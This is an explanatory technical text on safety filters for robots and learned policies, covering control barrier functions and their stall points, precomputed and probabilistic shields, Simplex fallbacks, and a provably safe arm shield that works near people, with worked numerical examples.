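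The general rule compares curvatures. At a stall point, ∇V = c∇h for some c ≥ 0. Let H_V and H_h be the matrices of second derivatives. For this type of robot, the stall point attracts if

v·(H_V − cH_h)v > 0 for every direction v along the surface.

The barrier function is h = ½|x − x_c|² − ½r², where x_c is the disc's centre and r is its radius. This gives c = 4.5/1.5 = 3. At the top, the expression along the surface is 6 − 3 = 3, so the point attracts. With equal weights, the expression is 1 − 3 = −2, so the point repels.

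The theorem of Reis and colleagues, as printed, requires a positive value in every direction, including the one perpendicular to the surface. Their example fails this requirement because its perpendicular value is 1 − 3 = −2. But their proof uses only directions along the surface, which is enough because the barrier condition already brings the robot to the surface at the rate α. *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* (Reis and Aguiar, 2024) states the condition only for directions along the surface and extends it to more general robots and several obstacles.

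The disc also has two unstable stall points, at about (1.37, 3.6) and (−1.37, 3.6). A robot that reaches the surface above them slides up to the trap, while one that reaches it below them slides down to the goal. Reis and colleagues report that even a robot starting at (4, 4), well away from the obstacle, gets stuck. This is partly because of the filter. If the robot's desired velocity is −∇V, a gain of 1 slows its approach from the side so much that it drifts upwards before it reaches the disc. With a very high gain, it would reach the disc at a height of about 3.4 and slide around to the goal.

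### Attempts to remove the stall points

Reis and colleagues put both aims into one program, with the barrier as a hard constraint and the decrease of V as a soft one, which the robot may violate subject to a penalty with weight p. Tan and Dimarogonas proved that, under certain conditions, raising p has no effect on a stall point at the surface. The example, with a disc of radius 2 centred at (0, 4), meets these conditions, so the point (0, 6) remains a stall point for every p. For some robots, the combined program can also create stall points away from the surfaces. Tan and Dimarogonas propose a modified program that adds a nominal controller and removes all of these. It also removes one type of stall point at the surface, but not the type in this example.

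To avoid stalls, Reis and colleagues rotate V around the goal while the robot is near the obstacle. A stall requires ∇V and ∇h to be parallel, so they add a third constraint that keeps the two gradients at an angle to each other close to the surface. The program then solves for a rotation speed along with the action. In their simulations, the robot reached the goal from all the starting points they had used before, including those from which it had got stuck. The method needs a V with unequal weights, since rotating a V with equal weights has no effect.

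Tan and Dimarogonas object that Reis and colleagues only assume that their extended program always has a solution. Topology supports the objection because, as with navigation functions, no continuous controller can bring the robot around an obstacle to the goal from every starting point. So from at least one starting point, either the robot never arrives or the program has no solution that varies continuously.

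A more modest aim is to make every unwanted stall point unstable. Reis and Aguiar call V compatible with a barrier if the goal is the only stable point. If the robot doesn't end up circling, it then misses the goal only from a set of starting points with measure zero. For linear robots and elliptical obstacles, they give a test for compatibility and a way to compute a compatible V. They also prove that, for certain types of system, at least one stall point remains at the surface.

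*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) shows that, besides causing stalls, a filter can make a stable robot circle forever or run off to infinity, and that attracting stall points can occur even when the safe set is convex. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) gives conditions under which a linear system with a single flat constraint stalls, runs off to infinity or reliably reaches its goal. With the method in *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026), engineers can design the nominal controller so that the filter never has to intervene, and prove that the robot stays safe and reaches its goal.

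A neural policy meets none of these papers' assumptions about the nominal controller, but engineers can train a controller with the filter in place. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) did this in simulation with one round obstacle. Before training, the obstacle had an attracting stall point where robots from a whole region of starting points ended up. After training, every simulated robot reached the goal. The nominal controller was linear. In theory, such a controller leaves at best a single unstable stall point, which is consistent with the simulated paths. For a large network, the simulated paths would be the only evidence.

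### Why a planner belongs above the filter

The margin and its gradient contain no information about where the wall ends, so a planner has to supply a waypoint beyond the end.

If a robot can move at any velocity and its desired velocity u_nom is the waypoint minus its position, splitting the work between planner and filter gives a partial guarantee. In any safe state with stationary obstacles, standing still satisfies every barrier condition. The filter outputs the valid velocity u closest to u_nom, so u_nom·u ≥ |u|². The robot therefore gets closer to the waypoint whenever it moves, and it cannot circle. It can stall only when it is at an obstacle's surface and u_nom points into that obstacle. No stall can occur as long as the planner supplies waypoints to which the robot has a clear straight line, and updates them when the filter pushes the robot off its route.

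A waypoint also helps with the unequal pull. If the robot is stuck at (0, 4.5) on top of the disc, a temporary goal at (2.5, 3) draws it to the right. From there, the original pull takes it around the lower half of the disc to the origin.

The planner and the filter have to use the same obstacle sizes. If the filter keeps the robot 30 centimetres from every surface and the planner assumes 20, the planner can send the robot into a passage that the filter blocks. The planner must also allow for the robot's lower speed in narrow gaps, since the robot may miss a time limit tuned for open floor.

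The guarantee no longer holds when a learned policy sits between the planner and the filter, because the policy's velocity might not point at the waypoint. Software can still detect most stalls by checking whether the policy keeps commanding motion, the filter keeps cancelling it, and the robot has not moved for a few seconds. It can then request another route from the planner.

### When no action satisfies every condition

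So far, we have assumed that the robot can choose any velocity. Real motors have limits, and the program may have no solution within them, as when a car is already too close to the wall to stop. Conditions can also conflict. If the wall ahead requires braking at 4 m/s² or more and a truck close behind limits braking to 2 m/s², no acceleration satisfies both. The solver then reports that the program is infeasible, and the theorem no longer applies.

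Reis and Aguiar prove that if a robot has no drift, meaning that it stands still when u = 0, this cannot happen in a safe state, however many barriers there are. Standing still always satisfies all of them. A robot with inertia has drift, because it keeps moving when its motors are off.

The usual solution is to build the limits into h. The margin d − v²/(2b) does this for the car, and full braking always satisfies its condition. For linear systems with flat constraints, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues compute the exact set of states in which the program has a solution and identify conflicts that no choice of gain can resolve (*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, 2026). Finding a suitable h is much harder for a robot arm with many joints and many obstacles to avoid.

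Some engineers soften the barrier condition so that the solver always returns an answer, but the robot may then enter the unsafe set. It is better to choose a fallback in advance for when the solver finds no answer, such as braking along a trajectory that the robot checked earlier.

### When the motors act on acceleration

For an arm, the commands determine accelerations, while the danger depends on distance. If h = d, the distance to a wall, then h' = −v, where v is the speed toward the wall. This expression does not contain the action, so a = 0 in the formula and the filter has nothing to adjust.

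The standard solution is a high-order control barrier function, for which Xiao and Belta published a general theory in 2022. It applies the barrier condition twice. The first condition, h' ≥ −α₁h, becomes v ≤ α₁d. The difference α₁d − v then serves as a second barrier with its own gain α₂. Its rate of change contains the acceleration u, and its condition is

u ≤ α₁α₂d − (α₁ + α₂)v.

If the robot starts with d ≥ 0 and v ≤ α₁d, both inequalities hold from then on.

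This can make the robot very cautious. When v = α₁d, the filter has to brake at α₁v. For the car with 8 m/s² of braking and a top speed of 20 m/s, α₁ can be at most 0.4, so at top speed the car must be at least 50 metres from the wall, while the braking-distance barrier requires only 25 metres. A higher α₁ would allow a shorter distance, but the program becomes infeasible at high speed.

Many robots, like Singletary and colleagues' drone, instead filter the velocity and let a fast inner controller follow it. Suppose that controller accelerates the robot by K times the difference between the filtered and the actual velocity. If the robot heads for a wall at the highest speed the filter allows, the distance obeys

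d'' + Kd' + Kαd = 0,

the equation of a damped spring. It avoids overshooting, and therefore a collision, if K ≥ 4α. With a barrier gain of 1, the inner controller has to remove velocity errors with a time constant of at most a quarter of a second. This helps to explain why, in Singletary and colleagues' simulation with inertia, the robot stayed safe at gains of 0.5 and 1 but not at 2.

### Commands at intervals

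The proof assumes that the filter corrects the action at every instant. A computer corrects it only every T seconds, and the robot keeps the same command in between. When the robot is a distance d from a wall, the filter permits a speed of up to αd. At that speed, the robot is d(1 − αT) from the wall after T seconds, so it stays safe if αT ≤ 1. With α = 5 and T = 0.4 seconds, the filter permits 2.5 m/s at half a metre. The robot would travel a metre before the next correction, so it would hit the wall.

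For a robot that can take on any velocity, the same rule covers every convex obstacle, because moving straight along the surface takes the robot away from it. The rule can fail inside a round room, where the same motion leads towards the wall. If the room has a radius of 2 metres and the robot moves along the wall at 2 m/s, 1 centimetre away from it, the filter detects no approach and does not change the command, and the robot hits the wall within 0.4 seconds.

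Running the filter faster shrinks this error. If that is not possible, engineers can tighten the condition by the most that the margin could lose between two corrections, or predict the next state and require

h(next state) ≥ (1 − αT) · h(current state).

The prediction needs a model of how the robot moves during the interval. This model is generally only approximate, so the margin must also cover its error.

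### Errors in the model

Suppose the real robot's velocity differs from the model's by up to w, because of wind or slipping wheels. If h is a distance, the filter now guarantees only

h' ≥ −αh − w,

and the same argument as before shows that a robot that starts safely keeps h ≥ −w/α. With w = 0.1 m/s and a gain of 1, it can end up 10 centimetres inside the forbidden zone. A higher gain reduces this. But the gain cannot exceed 1/T, so at T = 0.4 seconds the error still costs 4 centimetres.

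A robust barrier function adds the worst case, w, to the condition, so the model must predict h' ≥ −αh + w. When h is a distance, this is equivalent to enlarging every obstacle by w/α. In the 40-centimetre gap, enlarging the obstacles by 10 centimetres on each side leaves a 20-centimetre passage, and the robot's lowest speed drops from 0.61 to about 0.41 m/s. At w = 0.2 m/s, the gap closes and the robot has to go around.

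An error in an obstacle's measured position also requires a margin. If the measured distance may be 5 centimetres too large, the margin must be 5 centimetres. No margin compensates for an obstacle that the sensors miss. The drone's scanner measured distances in a single plane, so the filter would impose no constraint for a shelf that juts out above that plane.

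## A shield computed in advance from a model of the task

A barrier filter needs a formula for the safety margin, and for many robots nobody has a good one. If engineers can describe the robot and its surroundings with a finite number of states, a computer can find the safe states by elimination instead. The result is a shield. In its simplest form, it is a table that lists, for each state, the actions that leave the robot able to stay safe forever. If the model is right, the robot never breaks the safety rule, and the shield blocks only actions that could lead to a violation. But a robot arm has far too many states for such a table, and a coarse model may not match the real machine.

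### A game against the surroundings

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the method with a 100-litre water tank. A controller opens and closes the inlet valve and must never let the tank overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out at any time.

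The safety rule is written as an automaton, a machine with finitely many states. It updates its state at each step and enters an error state if the rule is violated. Its state also stores history that the rule depends on, such as how long ago the tank's valve last moved, which can't be determined from the water level alone. The method handles any rule whose violations show up after a finite time, so it guarantees safety but not liveness.

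A second automaton, the abstraction, describes the surroundings. It does not predict what will happen next, but only rules out what cannot happen. Together, the two automata define a game between the controller and an imaginary opponent who controls the surroundings. At each step, the opponent picks one of the possible observations and the controller picks an action. The opponent wins if the rule is ever violated. A computer solves the game by elimination:

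1. Mark every state except the error states.
2. Unmark every state in which the opponent has a move that leaves the controller no action leading to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until no more states drop out.

The remaining states are called the winning region. In each of them, at least one action keeps the game inside the region whatever the opponent does, and the shield allows exactly those actions. A robot that starts in the region therefore never leaves it.

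The game for the tank has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, well before it is full, because once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, and 6 more litres may flow in during that time.

### A robot in front of a wall

The braking car from the introduction becomes a game of this kind if distance and speed are whole numbers. Suppose the car is d cells from a wall and its speed v is 0, 1 or 2. At each step, it changes its speed by at most one and then moves v cells toward the wall. It crashes if d reaches 0 or less.

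The elimination removes only one state, (d = 1, v = 2). The robot can slow down to speed 1, but it still moves one cell and hits the wall. From every other state, the robot can avoid the wall. From (2, 2), for example, it brakes to speed 1, moves to d = 1 and stops there.

At (3, 1), the shield forbids accelerating but lets the robot brake or keep its speed. If the robot accelerated, it would move two cells without crashing, but it would then be in state (1, 2), from which a crash is unavoidable. The whole shield can be stated as a short rule: the robot may choose speed 1 only if it is at least two cells from the wall, and speed 2 only if it is at least four cells away.

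With a top speed of 3, the computation needs a second pass. The first pass keeps the state (3, 3) because the robot can brake to speed 2 and move without reaching the wall. But that move takes it to (1, 2), which the first pass removed, so the second pass removes (3, 3) too. In general, a robot at speed v needs more than v(v − 1)/2 cells to stop before the wall, which corresponds to the braking distance v²/(2b). The computer finds the states to remove without anyone having to derive this formula.

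This shield lets the robot reach every cell in front of the wall but also allows it to stand still forever, so whether the robot moves depends on the policy.

### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A preemptive shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-posed shield checks the action the policy has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. At (3, 1), a preemptive shield lets the policy brake or keep its speed, and a post-posed shield intervenes only if the policy chooses to accelerate.

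Alshiekh and colleagues' shield replaces an unsafe action with one fixed in advance, which can be any safe action. The shield may therefore stop the robot when keeping its speed would have been safe, whereas a barrier filter picks the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed. To reduce this problem, the policy can rank several actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one.

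Engineers can add a post-posed shield to a finished policy without retraining it. Both kinds of shield also work during training, so the robot can learn without crashing. In a simulation of a car driving around a block, the shielded learner never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In a grid world with a moving opponent, only a learner that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty when the shield corrected it found the best route. But without such a penalty, training does not discourage the policy from proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place afterward.

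### When the brakes sometimes fail

Suppose each attempt to slow down has a 10% chance of failing and leaving the speed unchanged. The imaginary opponent can then make every attempt fail, so the shield allows the robot only to stand still. The original method has this weakness because it blocks any action that could later lead to a bad state, however small the probability, as Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) describe in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*.

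A probabilistic shield accepts some risk. For each state s, a computer first calculates β(s), the probability of ever crashing if the robot behaves as safely as possible from then on. At speed 1 and d cells from the wall, the robot crashes only if the brakes fail d times in a row, so β is 10% at one cell and 1% at two.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available. Their shield allows an action if

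δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may carry up to twice the minimum risk. In the game PAC-MAN and a simulated warehouse, this shield reduced the number of safety violations, and the policies needed far fewer attempts to learn.

The rule does not limit the risk of a whole run, because each action's risk is calculated as if the robot will behave as safely as possible afterwards. But the policy can take another risky action at the next step. Suppose a task has 20 steps and even the safest action carries a 0.1% risk at each one. A robot that always takes the safest action fails in 2% of runs. With δ = 0.5, the shield lets the policy double the risk of the entire remaining task at every step, and a policy that always does so fails in 21% of runs.

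A fixed limit per step has the same problem, because small risks add up, as they did on PRM-RL's long routes. If a robot has a 1% chance of hitting a wall each time it approaches, it has a 63% chance of hitting it at least once in 100 approaches.

### A risk budget for the whole run

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by giving the robot a risk budget. It starts with a budget p, the acceptable probability of failure over the whole run. Along with each action a, the policy declares how much budget q(s′) it wants to have left in each possible next state s′. If q is the current budget and P(s′) is the probability that a leads to s′, the shield requires

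Σ P(s′) q(s′) ≤ q and q(s′) ≥ β(s′).

So the average budget must not grow, and the budget in each state must at least cover that state's unavoidable risk, β. In a crash state, β is 1, so the budget there must also be 1. The average budget over all runs starts at p and never rises, so at most a fraction p of the runs can end in a crash.

Suppose p is 5% and the robot brakes two cells from the wall at speed 1. With probability 10%, the brakes fail and the robot ends up one cell from the wall, where it needs a budget of 10%. This case uses 10% × 10% = 1% of risk, which leaves 4% for the 90% of cases in which the robot stops, or a budget of 4% / 0.9 ≈ 4.4% in each. Moving one cell closer would require 10%, so the shield does not let the robot drive on.

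But it lets the policy decide at random. The robot is allowed to move on with probability 44% if it otherwise stays parked forever. The average risk over all runs is then exactly 5%, but a robot that moves on has a 10% risk of crashing. A person near such a robot would probably want a limit on that risk, not just on the average.

In simulated tasks with 81 to more than 100,000 states, the shield kept the risk within its limit throughout training. Two common methods that handle safety within the learning algorithm also learned to respect the limit, but neither earned good rewards on every task. The shielded policy learned much more slowly than an unshielded one on two tasks that required getting past a field of lava, because the direct route was too risky and it had to find the bridge or a way around.

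Heck and colleagues prove that no ordinary shield can guarantee a limit on the total risk and still allow every safe policy. In their counterexample, the limit is 50% and the robot reaches one of two states with equal probability. Each state has a safe action and a fatal one, so a policy that takes the fatal action in only one state stays within the limit. But the shield's decision depends only on the state the robot has reached. To allow every safe policy, it must allow the fatal action in both states, and then a policy that always takes that action fails every time.

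The risk budget avoids this because the policy must divide it between the two possible states before chance determines which one occurs. The policy can assign the whole budget to either state, but not to both. An existing policy does not output such a division, so engineers would have to retrain it or write a rule that divides the budget.

For shields without a declared budget, Heck and colleagues propose compromises. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about what could have happened on other paths. It is safe, but in their experiments it allowed only what the original method allows. An optimistic shield assumes the best. It has a weaker guarantee, and in the experiments it blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. They also build shields step by step from recorded runs, adding permissions as long as the total risk stays within the limit. These shields are safe and considerably more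 permissive, but they can require very large amounts of data.

### Probabilities learned from data

The risk budget assumes that engineers know the probabilities. If they test the brakes 100 times and count 10 failures, their best estimate is 10%, but they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 16%. At 16%, the risk two cells from the wall at speed 1 is 2.6% instead of 1%. With a total budget of 2%, a shield that relies on the 10% estimate would let the robot drive there, even though the true risk may be over budget.

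*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each probability with a range and requires the budget to suffice for the worst values in it. The paper proves that the resulting shield allows exactly the policies that are safe for all values in the ranges. In the example, the shield would stop the robot from getting that close. After 10,000 tests with 1,000 failures, the upper limit falls to 10.5% and the risk to 1.1%, so the shield would let the robot drive there.

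In the experiments, the shields kept the robot safe and the rewards improved with more data, while a shield based on single estimates could violate the risk limit. The limit is guaranteed only if the ranges contain the true values and those values do not change. If the brakes wear out after the tests, for example, the shield relies on outdated data.

### Proofs about continuous motion

A computer can also prepare a shield in advance without dividing the world into cells. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, describe the motion with differential equations and prove safety in a proof assistant called KeYmaera X. One of their examples is a train that must stop before a point e. At least every T seconds, its controller chooses between braking at rate B and accelerating at rate A. At position x and speed v, the train may accelerate only if

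x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e.

The terms after x are the distance the train covers while accelerating for T seconds and the distance it then needs to stop. For a car at 20 m/s with B = 8 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and T = 0.4 seconds, they add up to 35.2 metres. This proof accounts for the time between commands, unlike the proof for the barrier filter.

The proof shows that x + v²/(2B) ≤ e holds throughout every control cycle and that the controller always has at least one permitted action. Software then turns the condition into a run-time check. If the policy commands acceleration when the condition is false, the shield brakes instead.

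The condition depends on B. If engineers assume the brakes are at their worst, the train has to start braking very early. Feng and colleagues' shield therefore starts with cautious bounds on unknown quantities and tightens them using measurements. Each new bound has a small probability of being wrong, and these probabilities may add up to at most ε.

Suppose a sensor measures the car's braking deceleration with random errors whose standard deviation is 1 m/s², and the acceptable probability of error is one in a million. After one reading of 8 m/s², the shield can rely on only 3.2 m/s², which means a stopping distance of 62 metres at 20 m/s. If 100 independent readings average 8 m/s², it can rely on 7.5 m/s², which reduces the stopping distance to 27 metres.

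The choice of measurements must not depend on their values, and no measurement may be reused in a later control cycle. Otherwise, a learned program that chooses the measurements could pick those with the most favourable errors, and the stated probability would be wrong.

The main theorem is that the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε if the real system satisfies the equations and the assumptions about measurement errors. In five simulated settings, unshielded policies crashed between 94 and 987 times on average during training, while the shielded ones never crashed. The checks added at most 15% to the computing time.

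One task shows why the updates matter. A robot had to cross a river at night and could see the bridge only from nearby with its lamp on. With updates, it learned to switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. When Feng and colleagues switched the updates off, the robot stayed safe but never learned the task.

The method requires an expert to write the equations and find a condition that remains true. The equations also have to allow for the changes that actually occur. In a version of the train example with hills, the shield can use a slope measurement from further back only because the proof assumes a limit on how fast the slope changes. If the rails suddenly turn icy and the model doesn't include that change, the theorem no longer applies.

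### The number of states

An arm with six joints has six angles and six velocities. With 50 values for each, the table would have 2.4 × 10²⁰ states. Even at one bit per state, it would fill about 30 million one-terabyte drives.

Leaving out whatever does not affect safety makes the model much smaller. The PAC-MAN shield, for example, can ignore which coins the player has collected. Jansen and colleagues report that in their experiments such reduced models were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full ones. But each moving object multiplies the number of states. On a factory floor with 100 positions, a service robot and three transporters that take turns have 400 million possible states, and a fourth transporter raises this to 50 billion. For a robot arm among people, safety depends on the angles and velocities, so little can be left out. Some shields avoid the precomputed table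 by simulating a fallback manoeuvre at run time.

### When the robot does not match its model

A finite model's guarantee holds only if the model includes everything the real robot might do, and with coarse cells this requires large safety margins. Suppose the robot in front of the wall sometimes rolls 1.2 cells when it should move one. If it starts at the edge of its cell nearest the wall, it can end up two cells closer instead of one. The model has to assume this worse case, so the extra fifth of a cell increases the room the robot needs at speed 2 from two cells to three. Smaller cells reduce the added margin, but halving their width in all 12 dimensions of an arm's state makes the table 4,096 times as large.

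Delay has a similar effect. If the brakes respond one step late, a robot at (2, 2) moves two cells and hits the wall, although the shield classifies that state as safe. Engineers have to include the delay in the model, and a robot at speed 2 then needs a distance of at least four cells.

Software can generate the model automatically when the task exists only in a simulator. The toolchain in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for small grid worlds with a single command, and users never have to inspect the model. The shield's model and the simulated world come from the same source. For a real robot, someone has to build the model from measurements and judgement.

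If the robot does something that the model excludes, the original construction by Alshiekh and colleagues counts it as a win for the controller, because the shield only has to work in surroundings that match the model. This makes sense for solving the game, but it means that the shield allows every action from then on, even though the model has just proved wrong. Engineers should therefore treat such an event as an alarm and stop the robot.

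## A fallback that can always stop the arm before a person reaches it

A shield computed in advance must cover every state, and a six-joint arm has too many states to store in a table. A running arm is in only one state at a time, so it is enough to check, a few hundred times per second, whether the arm could still stop before anyone reaches it. A short induction proof shows that an arm with this check never touches a person while it is moving, provided that the sensors locate everyone nearby and nobody moves faster than assumed. The proof does not guarantee that the arm will finish its task, and the check only helps robots for which standing still is safe.

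### Two controllers and a switching rule

The idea of keeping a trusted controller in reserve is older than robot learning. In the Simplex architecture, a decision module can replace an untrusted controller with a trusted fallback. Nesti and colleagues recount that engineers originally used this architecture to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system was running.

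Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, write down the switching rule for a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path on a sidewalk. Let R be the set of states from which the fallback can stabilise the robot without breaking a safety rule. At each control step, the decision module predicts the state x′ to which the policy's action would lead. The policy keeps control if

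x′ ∈ R and t ≥ t_switch + T_d,

where t_switch is the time at which the fallback last took over and T_d is the dwell time, the minimum time for which it then keeps control. The module has to look one step ahead because the fallback can no longer guarantee a recovery once the robot has left R. The dwell time prevents the two controllers from alternating so quickly that the robot becomes unstable, which can happen even if each controller is stable on its own.

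Engineers usually have to replace R with a smaller set that they can calculate, so the fallback sometimes takes over when there is no danger. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by computing recoverable regions in advance for different driving conditions and several fallback controllers. The robot then uses the regions that apply to its current conditions. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst.

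For an arm that works next to people, R also depends on where their hands and heads are. Computing R in advance would again require the enormous table, so the arm has to test its current situation while it moves.

### A check every four milliseconds

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, designed such a shield for a six-joint arm on a table at which a person is also working. Every 200 milliseconds, the policy outputs an intermediate goal, which consists of six joint angles. The shield runs every 4 milliseconds and plans two motions. The intended trajectory leads towards the intermediate goal with gentle acceleration, and the failsafe trajectory brings the arm to a full stop as fast as its joints allow. Slightly simplified, each step works as follows:

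1. Take the next 4 milliseconds of the intended trajectory and append a full stop.
2. Compute the space that each link of the arm sweeps during this motion.
3. Compute the space that each part of the person's body could reach in the same time.
4. If the arm and the person cannot touch, execute the 4 milliseconds of intended motion and store the new stop.
5. Otherwise, execute the stop stored earlier.

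The shield keeps checking while the arm brakes, and the arm resumes its motion as soon as a new step passes. The high rate lets the arm work closer to people, because a person moving at 2 m/s covers only 8 millimetres between two checks. If the shield ran only once per intermediate goal, that distance would be 40 centimetres.

### Why a stop is always available

The claim is that at the start of every step, the arm has a stored stop that begins in its current state and ends before anyone can touch the arm. The arm starts at rest, so the claim holds at the first step. Suppose it holds at some step. If the check passes, the arm executes the short intended motion, and the stop appended to that motion begins in the arm's new state. If the check fails, the arm executes the first 4 milliseconds of the stored stop, and the rest of that stop begins in the arm's new state. In both cases the claim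 holds at the next step, so by induction it holds at every step.

In the second case, the person has moved since the stored stop passed its check. The stop is still valid because the check covered every position the person could reach before the arm came to rest, rather than one predicted movement. This reasoning doesn't depend on the policy, so it also holds for an untrained network that picks its goals at random.

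The theorem covers only a moving arm. A person can still bump into an arm that has stopped, which Thumm and Althoff count as a safe collision.

To finish each check in time, they enclose every arm link and body part in a capsule, a cylinder with a half-sphere at each end. A capsule contains all points within a radius r of a line segment. Two capsules therefore overlap exactly when the distance between their segments is at most r₁ + r₂, which takes only a few arithmetic operations to test. In the simplest version, the person's capsule grows with time:

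r(t) = r₀ + δ + v_max · t,

where δ is the largest measurement error and v_max the highest speed at which a person can move. A forearm with a radius of 5 centimetres, measured to within 2 centimetres, becomes a capsule with a radius of 47 centimetres after 0.2 seconds. One verification step took half a millisecond on average.

The failsafe trajectory follows the path the arm was already on. Let q(s) be the joint angles at point s along the intended path, where s normally increases at rate 1. To brake, the shield lowers that rate to zero, so the arm passes through the same configurations more slowly until it stops. If the intended path avoids the table, braking along it does too, and the shield does not have to search for another collision-free path within 4 milliseconds. Once the person has left, the arm can continue from where it stopped.

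### How much room the arm needs

In Thumm and Althoff's set-up, a joint turns at up to 2 radians per second and can brake at 10 radians per second squared, so it needs 0.2 seconds to stop. (A limit on how abruptly the braking may begin and end adds about 0.025 seconds.) At the assumed top speed of 2 m/s, a person covers 0.4 metres in that time. If the gripper is 0.8 metres from the turning joint, it is moving at 1.6 m/s when braking begins and travels 0.16 metres before stopping. Allowing for a measurement error of 5 centimetres, the arm and the person must be at least 0.61 metres apart if they are moving towards each other.

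A slower arm needs much less room. At 0.5 radians per second, it stops in 0.05 seconds, and the three terms add up to 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.16 metres. The shield can therefore let a slow-moving arm work quite close to a person. At every speed, the margin must also allow for sensor delay, and it grows by 10 centimetres if the person's measured position is 50 milliseconds old.

The 2022 version also assumes that the arm follows its planned trajectory exactly. A real arm deviates slightly, so its capsules must be enlarged by the largest possible deviation, as FaSTrack does with obstacles. The group's later work includes this margin.

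### Training with and without the shield

Thumm and Althoff evaluated the shield in simulation, where the person followed a motion-capture recording of someone walking up to a table and using a wrench. They varied the person's position by up to 20 centimetres in each direction and the start time by up to a second. They trained the policy for 6,000 episodes, with a penalty at every step until the arm reached its goal. As a baseline, they trained the same policy without the shield.

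In the first experiment, which used random goals, the unshielded arm collided dangerously with the person in about 20% of episodes, while the shielded arm never did. Both reached the goal in about 65% of episodes by the end of training, so the shield did not lower the final success rate, although the unshielded policy learned slightly faster. The shielded arm failed in about 10% of episodes because the person walked into it while it was stationary, and in about 25% because it ran out of time. In most of the timeouts, the person was blocking the way to the goal.

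In the second experiment, the person stood in the direct path. The unshielded arm collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about a quarter during the second half, and it did not learn to reach the goal. The shielded arm learned to go around the person. Thumm and Althoff's explanation is that a collision ends an episode, so the shield gave the policy more chances to learn what comes afterwards. They also tried a large collision penalty and faster control for the unshielded arm, but neither improved its training.

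The experiment had no dangerous collisions, which shows that the software does what the proof requires. It doesn't show that a real workplace meets the proof's assumptions, because the simulator supplied the person's position, and the person's movements came from a single repeated recording that never reacted to the arm.

### Letting the arm touch people gently

A shield that forbids all contact during motion also prevents an arm from handing someone a tool. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) therefore lets the arm keep moving when it might touch a person, as long as its kinetic energy at the moment of possible contact is too low to cause injury.

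The energy limit depends on whether the arm could clamp a body part against a table or another link. When a gripper's edge hits a human hand, the limit is 0.02 joules if the hand could be trapped and 0.375 joules if it can move away. In one test, the arm struck with an effective mass of 4.26 kg, which by E = ½mv² limits its speed to about 0.1 m/s in the first case and 0.42 m/s in the second. The shield rules out clamping if, for instance, the gap is wider than the body part or the link is moving away from the table.

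To measure what each rule costs, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks next to a stationary arm. They then simulated how much of its planned motion the arm would have completed under different rules, compared with an arm that ignores people. With a blunt gripper, the averages were:

| Rule | Motion completed |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 6.8% |
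| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last possible moment, as in the 2022 shield | 59.2% |
| Allow gentle contact, always assuming that clamping is possible | 82.3% |
| Allow gentle contact, checking whether clamping is possible | 92.6% |

The new shield's advantage in simulation carried over to a real arm, where its completion rate was 93.7%, compared with 55.9% for the last-moment stop. Thumm and colleagues also had the arm strike a force sensor and a pendulum, and the forces and energies stayed within their limits.

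The new guarantee needs more assumptions than the old one. The energy limits for sharp tools rely on human skin resembling the animal dew claws used in an injury study. The proof also assumes that people do not move into a harmful contact, since a person who runs into a slow arm adds their own energy to the collision. It assumes a top human speed of 1.6 m/s, while the 2022 version used 2 m/s and cited the same standard on safety distances. A hand moving at 2 m/s travels 8 centimetres further in 0.2 seconds than the newer shield allows for.

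### What the industrial standard requires

The current edition of the safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, dates from 2025. Part 1 is for manufacturers and Part 2 for the companies that install robots in a workplace, as Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* explains. Part 2 now includes the rules for collaborative robots from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, lists three types of collaboration:

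- hand-guided control, in which a person leads the robot by hand
- speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot stops before a person can reach it
- power and force limiting, in which the robot may touch people within set limits

Thumm and Althoff's shield of 2022 belongs to the second type and the 2024 shield to the third.

According to Thumm and colleagues, the final draft of Part 2 also treated any contact as safe if the robot moves slower than 0.25 m/s. They object that this is too fast for heavy robots or sharp tools. With the effective mass above, a gripper at that speed has 0.13 joules of kinetic energy, more than six times their limit for an edge that traps a hand.

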